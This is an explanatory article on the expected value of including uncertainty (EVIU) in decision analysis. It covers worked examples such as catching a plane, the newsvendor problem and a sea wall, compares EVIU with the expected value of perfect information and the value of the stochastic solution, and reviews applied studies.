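# The expected value of including uncertainty: when modelling uncertainty beats a best guess

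## What does the expected value of including uncertainty measure, and how is it calculated?

The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is a measure from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. Almost any model that supports a decision has inputs nobody knows exactly, such as next year's demand for electricity or the length of a drive. Analysts commonly use one best guess for each input. They can instead describe each input by its possible values and their probabilities, which takes more work. EVIU is how much the decision improves on average when they use these probabilities instead of best guesses.

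Max Henrion introduced the measure in his 1982 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*. Chapter 12 of M. Granger Morgan and Henrion's textbook *Uncertainty* (1990) has the same title. It starts with Socrates, who thought he was wise because he knew how ignorant he was, and presents Bayesian decision theory as a way to put that idea into practice. The probabilities are subjective, meaning that they measure how strongly the analyst believes in each possible value, whether or not that belief is based on past frequencies.

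### Catching a plane

Henrion's favourite illustration is the choice of when to leave home for a flight. The traveller risks missing the plane by leaving too late and wasting time at the gate by leaving too early. The total time needed is the sum of three unknown times: the drive to the airport car park, the walk from there to the gate, and how long before departure passengers must be at the gate.

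A point estimate is a single number used for an uncertain quantity, such as its mean, median or most likely value. In this example, the traveller's point estimates are 60 minutes for the drive, 10 for the walk and 30 for the gate. A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value is. The drive time has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve and long delays are more common than equally large savings. Its median is 60 minutes and its geometric standard deviation is 1.3, so about two drives in three last between 46 and 78 minutes (60 ÷ 1.3 and 60 × 1.3). The walk time has a distribution of the same shape with a median of 10 minutes. The gate time has a triangular distribution from 20 to 40 minutes, with its peak at 30.

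The traveller also needs a loss function, a rule that measures how bad each decision would be for each value the uncertain quantities might take, here in minutes. Each minute between leaving home and the scheduled departure adds one minute of loss, and missing the flight adds roughly 400 more, though this penalty is also uncertain, with a median of 400 and a mean of about 412. Leaving 100 minutes ahead therefore gives a loss of 100 if the traveller turns out to need 95 minutes, and about 500 if the traveller needs 105.

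The expected loss of a decision is its average loss, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. There is rarely a neat formula for it, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws random values for the drive, walk, gate time and penalty from their distributions, calculates the loss for a given departure time, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of these losses is the expected loss of that departure time. Analysts do the same for every departure time under consideration, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

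Suppose one traveller adds up the point estimates, gets 100 minutes, and treats the sum as certain. This traveller leaves exactly 100 minutes ahead, because leaving earlier would waste time and leaving later would mean missing the plane. But the traveller needs more than 100 minutes slightly over half the time. The expected loss, estimated by simulation, is therefore 313.7 minutes, which is the 100 minutes plus a little more than half of the penalty for missing the plane. A second traveller uses the whole distribution and finds that leaving about 140 minutes ahead minimises the expected loss. The chance of missing the plane is then just under 3%, and the expected loss is 151 minutes. The EVIU is the difference between the two expected losses, 162.7 minutes.

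The expected value of including uncertainty is an average over many trips, so it may look wrong on any one day. On nearly half of all days, the first traveller catches the plane and has had 40 extra minutes at home. On most of the other days, the first traveller misses a flight that the second one catches, which is far worse than losing 40 minutes at home.

### The definition

Write $d$ for the decision, $x$ for the uncertain quantities and $L(d,x)$ for the loss. The calculation has three steps. The analyst first fixes $x$ at its point estimate $\hat{x}$ and finds the decision with the smallest loss:

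$$d_0 = \arg\min_d L(d,\hat{x})$$

Next comes the decision with the smallest expected loss over the whole distribution, which textbooks call the Bayes decision:

$$d^* = \arg\min_d E[L(d,x)]$$

The last step is to judge both decisions by the whole distribution and subtract:

$$EVIU = E[L(d_0,x)] - E[L(d^*,x)]$$

Where the model has a benefit to maximise instead of a loss to minimise, the signs change and nothing else does.

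The last step is the easiest to get wrong. The first traveller expects to spend 100 minutes but will lose 313.7 on average. The difference of 213.7 minutes is the forecast error, not the EVIU. The EVIU compares two decisions, both evaluated under the full distribution, and even a large forecast error may not change the decision.

*The value of knowing what you don't know*, a blog post from the makers of Analytica, a modelling program sold by a company that Henrion co-founded, calculates the value of including uncertainty from an example that involves no decision. In the example, the sellers of a hotel promise to make up the difference if yearly earnings fall below 4% of the sale price. On best guesses, the shortfalls over five years total 1.5 million dollars. A simulation puts their average at 3.4 million, and the post gives the difference of 1.9 million as the value of including uncertainty.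 If the sellers instead offered the guarantee for a separate fee of 1 million dollars, the buyer should accept on either estimate, so the EVIU would be zero. It would also be zero at a fee of 4 million, which the buyer should refuse on either estimate. The distribution affects the decision only when the fee is between the two estimates. At 2.5 million, a buyer who works from best guesses turns down something worth 3.4 million on average, and the EVIU is 0.9 million. Henrion gave a talk on this dependence in 2020. According to its abstract, in RISK-ACADEMY's *Why consider uncertainty*, EVIU depends on the structure of the decision and the loss function as well as on the amount of uncertainty.

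EVIU cannot be negative, because the Bayes decision $d^*$ has the lowest expected loss of all the available decisions, including $d_0$.

This guarantee holds only under the analyst's own distribution. If that distribution is bad, including it can do harm. Suppose the traveller always needs 95 minutes, and the second traveller is wrong to believe that the drive time varies widely. Leaving 140 minutes ahead instead of 100 then wastes 40 minutes a trip, despite a calculated gain of 162.7. A calculated EVIU is the gain the analyst should expect given their beliefs, and whether it is realised depends on how good those beliefs are.

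### Perfect information

Decision analysts already had a measure of how much uncertainty costs, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is the expected loss that a decision maker would avoid by learning the true value of $x$ before deciding:

$$EVPI = E[L(d^*,x)] - E[\min_d L(d,x)]$$

In the second term the minimum is inside the average, because someone with perfect information can pick the best decision for each value of $x$. A traveller who knew the total in advance would leave exactly that long before departure, and the loss would be the total itself, which averages about 102.5 minutes. The EVPI is therefore 151 minus 102.5, or about 48.5 minutes. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on Bayesian statistics, points out that no new information can be expected to reduce the loss by more than the EVPI, so a traffic forecast could be worth at most about 48.5 minutes to the second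 traveller.

EVPI predates Ronald Howard's 1966 article "Information value theory", which is often credited with the idea. *Value of Information* takes its definition from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the monetary version to Schlaifer in 1959.

EVPI and EVIU are both calculated from the expected loss of the Bayes decision. EVPI is how much that loss would fall if the uncertainty were removed. EVIU is how much the expected loss falls when someone who ignored the uncertainty switches to the Bayes decision, with the uncertainty itself unchanged. In the flight example, the first traveller's expected loss of 313.7 minutes has three parts: 102.5 are unavoidable, not knowing the true time adds 48.5 (the EVPI), and treating it as known adds another 162.7 (the EVIU). Recovering the 48.5 minutes requires new information,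 but the traveller can recover the 162.7 using beliefs they already hold.

### The value of the stochastic solution

Operations researchers call the same comparison the value of the stochastic solution. John Birge published a paper with that title in 1982, the year of Henrion's thesis. It dealt with stochastic linear programs, which are optimisation models in which some inputs are random. In the usual two-stage form, the planner makes some decisions before the random quantities become known (how many power stations to build) and the rest afterwards (how hard to run each one). Birge observed that people rarely used such models in practice, largely because of their complexity, and that a common way to assess one without solving it was to put bounds on the EVPI. He instead put bounds on the benefit of solving the stochastic program over solving an ordinary one with averages in place of the random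 inputs.

That benefit is called the value of the stochastic solution (VSS). It equals EEV minus RP, where EEV is the expected cost of the plan made from averages and RP (for "recourse problem") is the expected cost of the plan made from the full model. If $L(d,x)$ is the cost of the early decision plus that of the cheapest response once $x$ is known, then EEV is $E[L(d_0,x)]$ and RP is $E[L(d^*,x)]$, so VSS is EVIU with means as the point estimates. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) draws on Albert Madansky's 1960 work to order the costs. The expected cost with perfect information is at most RP, which is at most EEV. The first gap is the EVPI and the second is the VSS.

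That ordering doesn't determine which gap is wider. In a sample problem in the documentation of LINGO, an optimisation program from the company LINDO, the three costs are 1,326.7, 1,400 and 1,479.4. The EVPI is then 73.3, and the VSS, which LINGO labels the value of "modeling uncertainty", is 79.4. The two can also be very different. *Securing the Flow* (2026), a study of shipping routes and fuel storage in case a sea passage closes, has a VSS of 787 and an EVPI of 16, on a total cost of about 58,400. The best reason for measuring the VSS separately is that a planner who looked only at the EVPI would conclude that uncertainty hardly mattered there, when ignoring it costs nearly fifty times as much as failing to remove it.

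### The choice of baseline

The analyst's choice of distribution and loss function determines a problem's EVPI. EVIU also depends on the decision someone would have made if they had ignored uncertainty, and there is no single right way to choose that decision.

Birge's baseline uses means, while Henrion's baseline and, in most cases, the EVIU function in Analytica's *Expected value of information* use medians. In the flight example, the medians add up to 100 minutes and the means to about 102.5, because occasional very long drives pull the mean up. Using means instead of medians reduces the EVIU by about 25. Adding a 20-minute safety margin to the best guess, without using any probabilities, reduces it much further.

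| Minutes before departure | How the traveller arrives at it | Chance of missing the plane | Expected loss (minutes) | EVIU (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sum of medians | just over 50% | 314 | 163 |
| 102.5 | Sum of means | 45% | 289 | 138 |
| 120 | Sum of medians plus a 20-minute margin | 15% | 181 | 30 |
| 140 | Full distribution | 3% | 151 | 0 |

A crude habit therefore provides more than four-fifths of the benefit. The remaining EVIU of 30 minutes is smaller than the EVPI of 48.5 minutes, so this traveller might gain more from checking the traffic than from building a model.

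The same doubt applies to Henrion's own numbers. In the downloadable model from *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, a traveller who ignores uncertainty leaves 80 minutes ahead and has about an even chance of missing the plane, while the best time to leave is around 110 minutes ahead. Henrion counts only wasted time as loss, whereas the figures above count the whole journey. The EVIU is the same either way, because the journey time does not depend on when the traveller leaves and so cancels out in the subtraction. But hardly anyone plans a trip to the airport with an even chance of missing the flight. The EVIU of 163 minutes is correct, but it measures the improvement over a plan that few travellers would make, and readers can't easily interpret an EVIU without knowing its baseline.

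One remedy is to calculate the measure for several best guesses. Riepin, Möbius and Müsgens (2020), in *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems*, did this for investment in European power stations, using three official scenarios for the future. They call the measure the expected cost of ignoring uncertainty, and they calculated it for the average of the three scenarios and for each scenario on its own. Assuming a single scenario is closer to how planners behave than using the average, since an organisation that ignores uncertainty is quite likely to pick a reference scenario and stick with it.

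An analyst can also ignore uncertainty in some inputs and keep it in others, and Analytica has a function that computes the EVIU one input at a time. In the flight example, the drive accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance in total time. A traveller who modelled uncertainty only in the drive, and fixed the walk at 10 minutes and the gate at 30, would leave about 139 minutes ahead and lose a few seconds on average compared with modelling uncertainty in all three.

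### Units and risk aversion

Some decision makers do not want to minimise average loss. A risk-averse person, for example, might prefer a safe 24,000 dollars to an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000. Decision theory describes such a person by a utility function, which scores each outcome so that the best choice has the highest average score. One can define EVIU as a difference in expected utility, but a fair objection is that utility has no natural scale. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred leaves every choice the same and makes the EVIU a hundred times bigger, so its size means nothing by itself.

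When losses are in minutes or money and the decision maker cares about the average, the EVIU already has meaningful units. With risk aversion, it is in arbitrary units of utility, but the benefit can be measured in money by using the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person would find exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose option A leaves someone with a total wealth of either 10,000 or 40,000 dollars, with equal probability, and option B leaves them with 24,025 dollars for certain. If the person ignores the uncertainty and treats A as worth its mean of 25,000 dollars, they pick A. Now let utility be the square root of wealth. A has an average utility of 150 (halfway between 100 and 200) and B has a utility of 155, so B is better and the EVIU is 5 units of utility. The certainty equivalent of A is 150 squared, or 22,500 dollars, so picking B is worth 1,525 dollars more to this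 person. Rescaling the utility doesn't change that figure.

The same argument has arisen in the literature on the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility, the measure of Raiffa and Schlaifer, from the buying price, the most that a person should pay for the information, which Howard used in 1967. It advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare different decision problems when attitude to risk is important. The same advice applies to EVIU. If utility is exponential, so that a person's aversion to a given gamble does not change with wealth, the buying price for the better decision equals the difference between certainty equivalents. With other utility functions the two can differ somewhat, because paying makes the person poorer and so changes their attitude to risk.

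## When does ignoring uncertainty cost nothing, and when does it cost a lot?

Ignoring uncertainty increases expected loss only when it leads to a worse decision, which is why the hotel guarantee had an EVIU of zero at some fees and a positive one at others. Whether it does depends largely on the shape of the loss function. For some shapes, a plan based on the inputs' mean values is always best, however uncertain those inputs are.

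### When the mean is enough

Suppose the loss has the form

$$L(d,x) = a(d) + b(d)\,x + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a part of the loss that the decision cannot affect. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $x$. The true expected loss is $a(d) + b(d)\mu + E[c(x)]$. An analyst who puts the mean into the model calculates $a(d) + b(d)\mu + c(\mu)$ instead. The gap between the two is the same for every decision, so the same decision minimises both and the EVIU is zero.

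In the simplest problems of this form there is no $c(x)$, and the loss is linear in the unknown. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of choosing between a route with a known cost of 1 and one with a random cost. Only the mean of the random cost matters, so using a different best guess can lead to the wrong choice. If the random route costs 0.5 with probability 60% and 3 otherwise, its median cost is 0.5 and its mean is 1.5. A driver who uses the median takes the random route, which costs 0.5 more per trip on average than the known one.

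Squared-error loss also fits, because $(d-x)^2 = d^2 - 2dx + x^2$ and the decision has no effect on the last term. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $x$,

$$E[(d-x)^2] = (d-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Under squared error, the best decision is $d = \mu$, so using the mean adds no loss. The remaining loss of $\sigma^2$ is the EVPI. Using the median $m$ instead adds $(\mu - m)^2$, which is usually small. The drive in the flight example has a median of 60 minutes and a mean of about 62.1, so using the median would add 4.4 to the loss, compared with a variance of about 275.

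The best single forecast depends on the loss function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists the median as the best forecast under absolute error. If the loss depends only on the size of the error and grows with it, and the distribution is symmetric with one peak, then the mean, median and mode coincide and any of them will do. If the distribution is skewed, the analyst needs to know which one a forecaster has reported, and often doesn't. Gneiting notes that forecasters asked only for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or some other point of the distribution.

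Certainty equivalence extends the squared-error result to decisions repeated over time. Suppose the next state of a system is a linear function of its present state, the controller's action and a random shock, and the loss is quadratic. The best rule is then the same as if the future were known, with average forecasts in place of the unknown values. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with code, credits this result to Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957). In its numerical example, the best action offsets about 0.52 of the current deviation from target whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3. The larger shocks add about 252 to the expected loss, and modelling them does not reduce this loss. New data can still be valuable in such problems. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, found that with quadratic payoffs the value of new data depends only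 on how far the data may shift the means.

The result fails if the effect of the action is itself uncertain. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) studied this problem in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*. Suppose the target is 10, each unit of action moves the system by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. Someone who used only the mean would choose 10 units, with an expected loss of 25. But bigger actions make the outcome more variable, so the best choice is 8 units, with an expected loss of 20. The EVIU is the difference between the two expected losses, which is 5.

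### Lopsided costs

Planning from averages can also be safe when costs are linear. In *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, Birge (1979) showed that in a two-period problem, the first decision based on averages is the best one if it remains workable whatever happens. Stock ordering breaks this condition because a shop cannot sell what it did not order.

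In the standard version, the newsvendor problem, a seller orders $q$ units before knowing the demand $x$. Each unit of unmet demand costs $s$ and each unsold unit costs $h$. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that demand is at most $q$. One more unit saves $s$ if demand exceeds $q$ and wastes $h$ if it does not, so ordering more is worthwhile as long as $s(1-F(q))$ is greater than $hF(q)$. The best order $q^*$ is where the two are equal:

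$$F(q^*) = \frac{s}{s+h}$$

The seller should order a quantile of demand, meaning the level that demand stays below with a given probability. *Introduction to Stochastic Programming* (Birge and Louveaux, 2011) derives the same rule from prices. A missed sale costs the selling price minus the purchase price, and an unsold newspaper costs the purchase price minus any refund from the publisher.

Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the per-unit costs of ordering too much and too little add up to 10. A seller who plans on the mean orders 100 and loses 79.8 on average, however the 10 is split between the two costs. Perfect information would remove all the loss, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) equals the expected loss from the best order the seller could place without it.

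| Shortage cost | Surplus cost | Best order | EVPI | EVIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 79.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 116.8 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 44.7 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 146.5 | 5.3 | 74.5 |

Demand is equally uncertain in every row. When shortage costs 9 and surplus costs 1, the seller should order the 90th percentile of demand, which cuts the expected loss from 79.8 to 35.1. Doubling the standard deviation would double every EVIU in the table, so the EVIU in the first row would remain zero.

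The seller needs only one number, the 90th percentile, but asking for a best guess doesn't produce it. Collecting more data on average demand doesn't help either, and *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls ordering the expected demand "fundamentally inconsistent" for this reason. However, *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) finds that single forecasts are enough for many linear and quadratic problems, and for problems with penalties for over- and under-use, if the forecasting model is trained on the cost of the resulting decisions.

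Flood protection can be even more lopsided. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) models 122 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas under 27 equally likely storms. Planners with a fixed budget choose how many feet of protection to build at each site, and damage depends on how far the water rises above that protection. A nursing home that floods nine feet deep in one storm and stays dry in the other 26 has an average flood depth of four inches, so a planner who uses averages sees almost nothing to protect against. The resulting plan has an expected loss of about 766 million dollars whether the budget is 50, 300 or 600 million, because extra protection appears useless. Planning for the separate storms reduces the loss to about 556, 202 and 10 million at those three budgets. The VSS is 210, 564 and 755 million, and the EVPI is 121, 22 and 10 million (at the lowest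 budget, the study measures the two under slightly different limits on disruption to care). These figures assume that no site has any protection already, which probably makes them too high.

### Cliffs and irreversible choices

In the flight example, the loss jumps as soon as the traveller misses the plane, so arriving a minute too late is as bad as arriving an hour too late. The EVIU can be very large in such problems because a plan based on best guesses often leaves no margin for error.

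Suppose a town pays 1 million dollars per metre for a sea wall, and a flood that tops the wall does 1,000 million of damage. The peak water level is normally distributed with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Planning on the mean gives a 5-metre wall, which fails half the time, for an expected loss of 505 million including the wall. The best wall is about 8.5 metres high and has an expected loss of 8.7 million, so the EVIU is 496 million. If a flood did twice the damage, the EVIU would roughly double, although the best wall would be only 20 centimetres higher. As with the flight, a crude safety margin recovers nearly all of the EVIU. Adding 3 metres to the mean gives an expected loss only about 0.6 million above that of the best plan. If the town already has a 12-metre wall, both methods lead it to build nothing, so the EVIU is zero.

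Some losses are severe because nobody can undo them, like the collapse of a fish stock. An irreversible decision can also be costly without a catastrophe. Suppose a company can build a mine now for 100, or spend 5 to wait a year, learn what the mine is worth, and then decide. The mine is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. If the company assumes the mean value of 110, building now earns 10 and waiting earns 5, so it builds. But if it waited, it would build only in the good case, which earns 40 on average, or 35 after the cost of waiting. The EVIU is the difference between 35 and 10, which is 25. If the company could instead sell a bad mine back for the full 100, building now would earn 40 on average, and the best guess would have led to the right choice.

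### Risk aversion

Payoffs that are linear in money stop being linear once the decision maker dislikes risk. Suppose an investor has 100,000 dollars, and an asset beats the safe return by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. On the mean alone, the investor should put in everything. With normally distributed returns and exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of investing $d$ dollars is

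$$0.05\,d - \frac{r}{2}(0.2\,d)^2$$

where $r$ measures risk aversion. If $r$ is 0.000025, investing all 100,000 is worth exactly nothing to this person, because the penalty for risk cancels the average gain. Investing 50,000 is best and is worth 1,250 dollars, which is what ignoring the uncertainty costs.

The penalty grows with the square of the stake, so risk aversion matters much less for small decisions. If the same investor had only 10,000 dollars to invest, investing it all would be best with or without the penalty. Rice treated leaving out risk aversion as a simplification and derived its approximate cost, which an analyst can compare with the effort of measuring someone's attitude to risk.

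### Curved models

In many models, the result $f(x)$ follows a curve as the input $x$ changes, so the result at the average input differs from the average result. By Jensen's inequality, $E[f(x)] \ge f(E[x])$ if $f$ is convex (it curves upwards), and the inequality is reversed if $f$ curves downwards.

Travel time is convex in speed, so calculating it from the average speed underestimates the average time. Suppose a car is equally likely to cover 120 miles at 40 or 80 miles an hour. At the average speed of 60, the trip would take 2 hours, but the possible times are 3 hours and 1.5 hours, which average 2.25. This error matters only if it changes the traveller's choice. If a train takes 2.1 hours, a traveller who relies on the 2-hour estimate will wrongly choose the car and lose 9 minutes on average. If the train takes 2.5 hours, the car is the better choice on either estimate.

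Kinks have the same effect. Birge and Louveaux describe a farmer who earns 36 dollars a ton on the first 6,000 tons of sugar beets and 10 dollars a ton beyond that. Yields are average, 20% above average or 20% below, with equal probability. Planning on average yields, the farmer plants 300 acres of beets to produce exactly 6,000 tons and expects 216,000 dollars for them. A good year adds only 12,000 dollars and a bad year subtracts 43,200, so beet revenue averages 205,600. The best plan has 250 acres of beets, which produce no more than 6,000 tons even in a good year. It raises the farm's expected profit from 107,240 to 108,390 dollars, a VSS of just 1,150, even though the forecast based on average yields overstated beet revenue by 10,400.

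Multiplying means is safe when the factors are independent, because then $E[xy] = E[x]E[y]$. In general,

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

where the covariance is positive if the factors tend to be high together. Suppose a programme reaches 1,000 or 3,000 people and gives each of them 1 or 3 units of benefit, with every value equally likely. The product of the means is 4,000. That is the right average if reach and benefit are independent. If the benefit is high exactly when the reach is, the average is 5,000, and if it is high exactly when the reach is low, the average is 3,000. A factor that appears twice is correlated with itself, so the mean of $x^2$ is greater than the square of the mean by the variance of $x$.

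Putting mean values into a ratio can give the wrong average even when the inputs are independent. If a charity has 1,200 dollars and nets cost either 2 or 6 dollars each, dividing by the mean price of 4 dollars gives 300 nets. The charity will get either 600 or 200, an average of 400. An analyst who used the mean price could reject the nets in favour of something worse.

### Why neither EVIU nor EVPI bounds the other

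As in the flight example, EVIU and EVPI add up to the gap between the point-estimate decision and perfect foresight. Either can be zero while the other is positive. When shortage and surplus costs are equal, the newsvendor's EVIU is zero but the EVPI is 79.8, and the EVPI grows without limit as demand becomes more variable.

The reverse case arises only when one decision is best in every possible outcome but the point estimate leads to a different one. Suppose a factory is always either very dry or very humid. A part designed for medium humidity costs 1 but breaks in both conditions, which costs another 10, while an all-weather part costs 2 and never breaks. At average humidity, which never occurs, the cheaper part looks best. The EVIU is 9, and the EVPI is zero because the all-weather part is the best choice whatever the humidity. Birge and Louveaux give another example, in which several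 decisions tie at the average and the planner happens to pick a bad one. The VSS is then 2.75 and the EVPI is zero. They consider such ties far from exceptional in linear programs.

Nor does the amount of uncertainty settle the matter. In another of Birge and Louveaux's examples, each unit ordered costs 6 and each unit of mismatch with demand costs 10. By the quantile rule, the best order is the 20th percentile of demand. Demand has a mean of 1/2 in all three of these cases:

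| Possible demands | Variance | EVPI | VSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely | 1/36 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 (20%) or 5/8 (80%) | 1/16 | 2 | 0 |

The last distribution has more than twice the variance of the first, yet ignoring the uncertainty does not increase the expected loss. This is because any order between 0 and 5/8 is a 20th percentile of that distribution, and the mean is in that range.

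In linear planning problems where the costs per unit are known and only quantities such as demands or yields are uncertain, Jensen's inequality implies that the forecast result of a plan made from averages is at least as good as the average result with perfect foresight. The EVIU and EVPI together therefore cannot exceed the plan's forecast error, the gap between its forecast and average results. The farmer expected a profit of 118,600 dollars and would average 107,240, an error of 11,360, while the VSS and EVPI add up to 8,166. Simulating the plan is therefore a quick check. If its average result matches the forecast, neither a better model of the uncertainty nor more information can improve the decision.

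## How large has the benefit been in applied studies?

Published estimates range from zero to nearly all of a decision's expected cost. Two studies from the 1990s, one of a polluted harbour and one of fishing, reached opposite results. The shape of the loss function probably explains most of the difference.

### A harbour and a fishery

The sediment of New Bedford Harbor, in Massachusetts, contains polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic industrial chemicals that build up in fish. *Risk‐based environmental remediation* (Dakins, Toll and Small, 1994) studied how much of the sediment to remove, using a model that predicts the volume needed to bring the PCB level in winter flounder within a set limit. The baseline decision is based on the volume the model gives when every input has a single value. Taking account of the uncertainty was worth about 20 million dollars (the EVIU), more than the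 16 million or so that eliminating it would have been worth (the EVPI).

The likely reason is that the two mistakes have very different costs. Removing too much sediment wastes money on dredging and disposal, while removing too little leaves the fish above the limit, and the dredgers may have to come back. The newsvendor's problem is much the same. When a shortage cost nine times as much as a surplus, the EVIU was 44.7 and the EVPI 35.1, almost the same ratio as in the harbour. A harbour where each cubic yard wrongly left behind costs about nine times as much as each one removed unnecessarily would therefore give a similar result, provided the best guess is near the middle of the distribution. If the best guess is too low, a smaller difference in costs is enough.

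Frederick and Peterman (1995), in *Choosing Fisheries Harvest Policies*, simulated fish stocks whose managers set the allowable catch from point estimates. Nobody knew exactly how many fish there were or how many young a given number of adults would produce, and the number of young also varied from year to year. Frederick and Peterman searched for the adjustment to the catch that gave the highest expected yield, with later catches discounted. The best adjustment varied considerably between stocks and harvest policies, but it usually increased the expected yield only slightly. The exception was a version of the model with a threshold, where overfishing could make the stock collapse permanently.

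Without a threshold, a fishery's long-run yield hardly changes when the fishing rate is close to the best one. In the simplest textbook model, fishing 10% more or less than the best rate lowers the yield by only 1%. A manager whose best guess is 10% too high therefore gains about 1% by correcting it. With a threshold, losses can rise abruptly, because one bad year of overfishing can eliminate all future catches.

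Frederick and Peterman concluded that point estimates may often be nearly optimal, and they warned managers against arbitrary adjustments for uncertainty. A crude safety margin recovered most of the EVIU in the flight and sea wall examples, but those margins did little harm compared with the disaster they prevented. A fishery with no threshold has no such disaster to prevent, and in the textbook model an unnecessary 20% cut in fishing lowers the yield by 4%.

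### Recent results

Four papers from November 2025 to October 2026 report the measure as the VSS and show how much it varies. Cavellucci and Usberti (2026), in *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration Under Load Uncertainty*, chose which switches to open and close in electricity networks to reduce power losses in the wires. Cheng, Cheng and Bai (2025), in *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market*, planned a year for a fleet of cargo ships with no fixed schedule. The other two are the fuel storage and flood protection studies from the earlier sections.

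The table gives VSS and EVPI as percentages of the expected cost or profit of the plan made from averages. Some of the papers report percentages of a different total, so their figures can differ from these.

| Study | Decision | VSS | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavellucci and Usberti | Switches in 12 electricity networks | 0 in seven networks, at most 0.04% in the rest | no figure |
| *Securing the Flow* | Shipping routes and fuel stocks | 1.3% | 0.03% |
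| Cheng and colleagues | Routes, cargoes and speeds of 15 ships | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* | Flood protection with a budget of 50, 300 or 600 million dollars | 27%, 74%, 99% | 16%, 3%, 1% |

The electricity result follows from the choice of scenarios, which scale every customer's load together to 70%, 100% or 130% of normal. Losses grow roughly with the square of the load, so each scenario multiplies the losses of every layout by roughly the same factor. The expected loss of any layout is about 1.105 times its loss at normal load, and the layout that is best at normal load is also best on average. Even the 0.04% is doubtful, because it comes from a network where the solver ran out of time. In the ten networks where it finished both problems, the two plans never differed by more than 0.002%. Choosing a better layout still cut expected losses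 by 32% on average compared with the existing one.

In the fuel study, the plan made from averages opens 13 of 28 possible transport links, and the plan that models uncertainty opens 18. The extra links probably cost little compared with running short of fuel when a sea passage closes. Once they are open, knowing in advance which passage will close saves almost nothing, which would explain the very small EVPI.

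The shipping company's expected profit is 4.270 million dollars if it ignores uncertainty, 4.385 million if it includes it and 4.502 million with perfect information. Including uncertainty therefore adds about half as much profit as perfect information would. Percentage gains in profit probably make the benefit look bigger than it is, because profit can be a small difference between large revenues and large costs. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point when they test their solution method. In their example, cutting costs by about 1% turns a loss of 1 million dollars into break-even.

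The flood figures depend heavily on which single estimate serves as the baseline. Protecting every site against the worst of the 27 storms would cost about 619 million dollars. With that budget, a planner who used the worst flood depth at each site as the single estimate would prevent all losses, so the EVIU would be zero. The 99% figure shows that the average depth is a very poor estimate to plan from, but a planner could find a much better one without using probabilities.

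The benefit may also depend on the number of options. In *Charging station location planning for electric trucks under demand and grid uncertainty* (2026), the VSS is below 1% in the smallest test cases. When planners have more options, a plan based on average conditions is more likely to miss the good ones.

### Calculated and observed gains

These figures are all calculated rather than observed, and a calculated EVIU is only as reliable as the distribution it assumes. Some of the distributions have little supporting evidence. The fuel study uses its authors' own probabilities for its nine scenarios. Cheng and colleagues used randomly generated data, and they acknowledge that the size of the benefit in practice depends on the true distribution. The flood study has a firmer basis because it starts from 27 real storms and scales up their rainfall using climate projections, but it still assumes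 that all the storms are equally probable.

Nobody can check the 20 million dollars for New Bedford Harbor against experience either. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose to dredge about 450,000 cubic yards of sediment (*Record of Decision for the Upper and Lower Harbor Operable Unit*, 1998), and nobody will see what a different cleanup would have cost. Observing an EVIU would require many similar decisions with known outcomes, so that analysts could score both methods on each.

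The EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), written for the US programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, presents the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) as the value of carrying out a probabilistic risk assessment. Its flowchart recommends the assessment if the EVIU exceeds the cost. But calculating the EVIU requires a loss function and a Monte Carlo simulation of the risk, so analysts have to do most of the assessment before they know whether it is worth doing.

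### Overconfident distributions

The most common fault in these distributions is probably that they are too narrow. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reviews evidence that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value typically falls outside it 20–45% of the time. Physicists do little better. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that 10–40% of new measurements of physical constants were more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value, when about 2% should have been. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, perhaps because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn how each one turned out.

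Hammitt and Shlyakhter measured how overconfidence affects the EVPI, using 382 official forecasts of US energy demand in 1990. They assumed squared-error loss, for which the EVPI is the variance, and treated each forecast's published range as one standard deviation either way. The actual squared errors were on average 668 times what a normal distribution of that width implies. Much of this comes from 67 forecasts that missed by more than ten standard deviations. Without them the factor is about 15, so the published ranges still greatly understated the value of better information.

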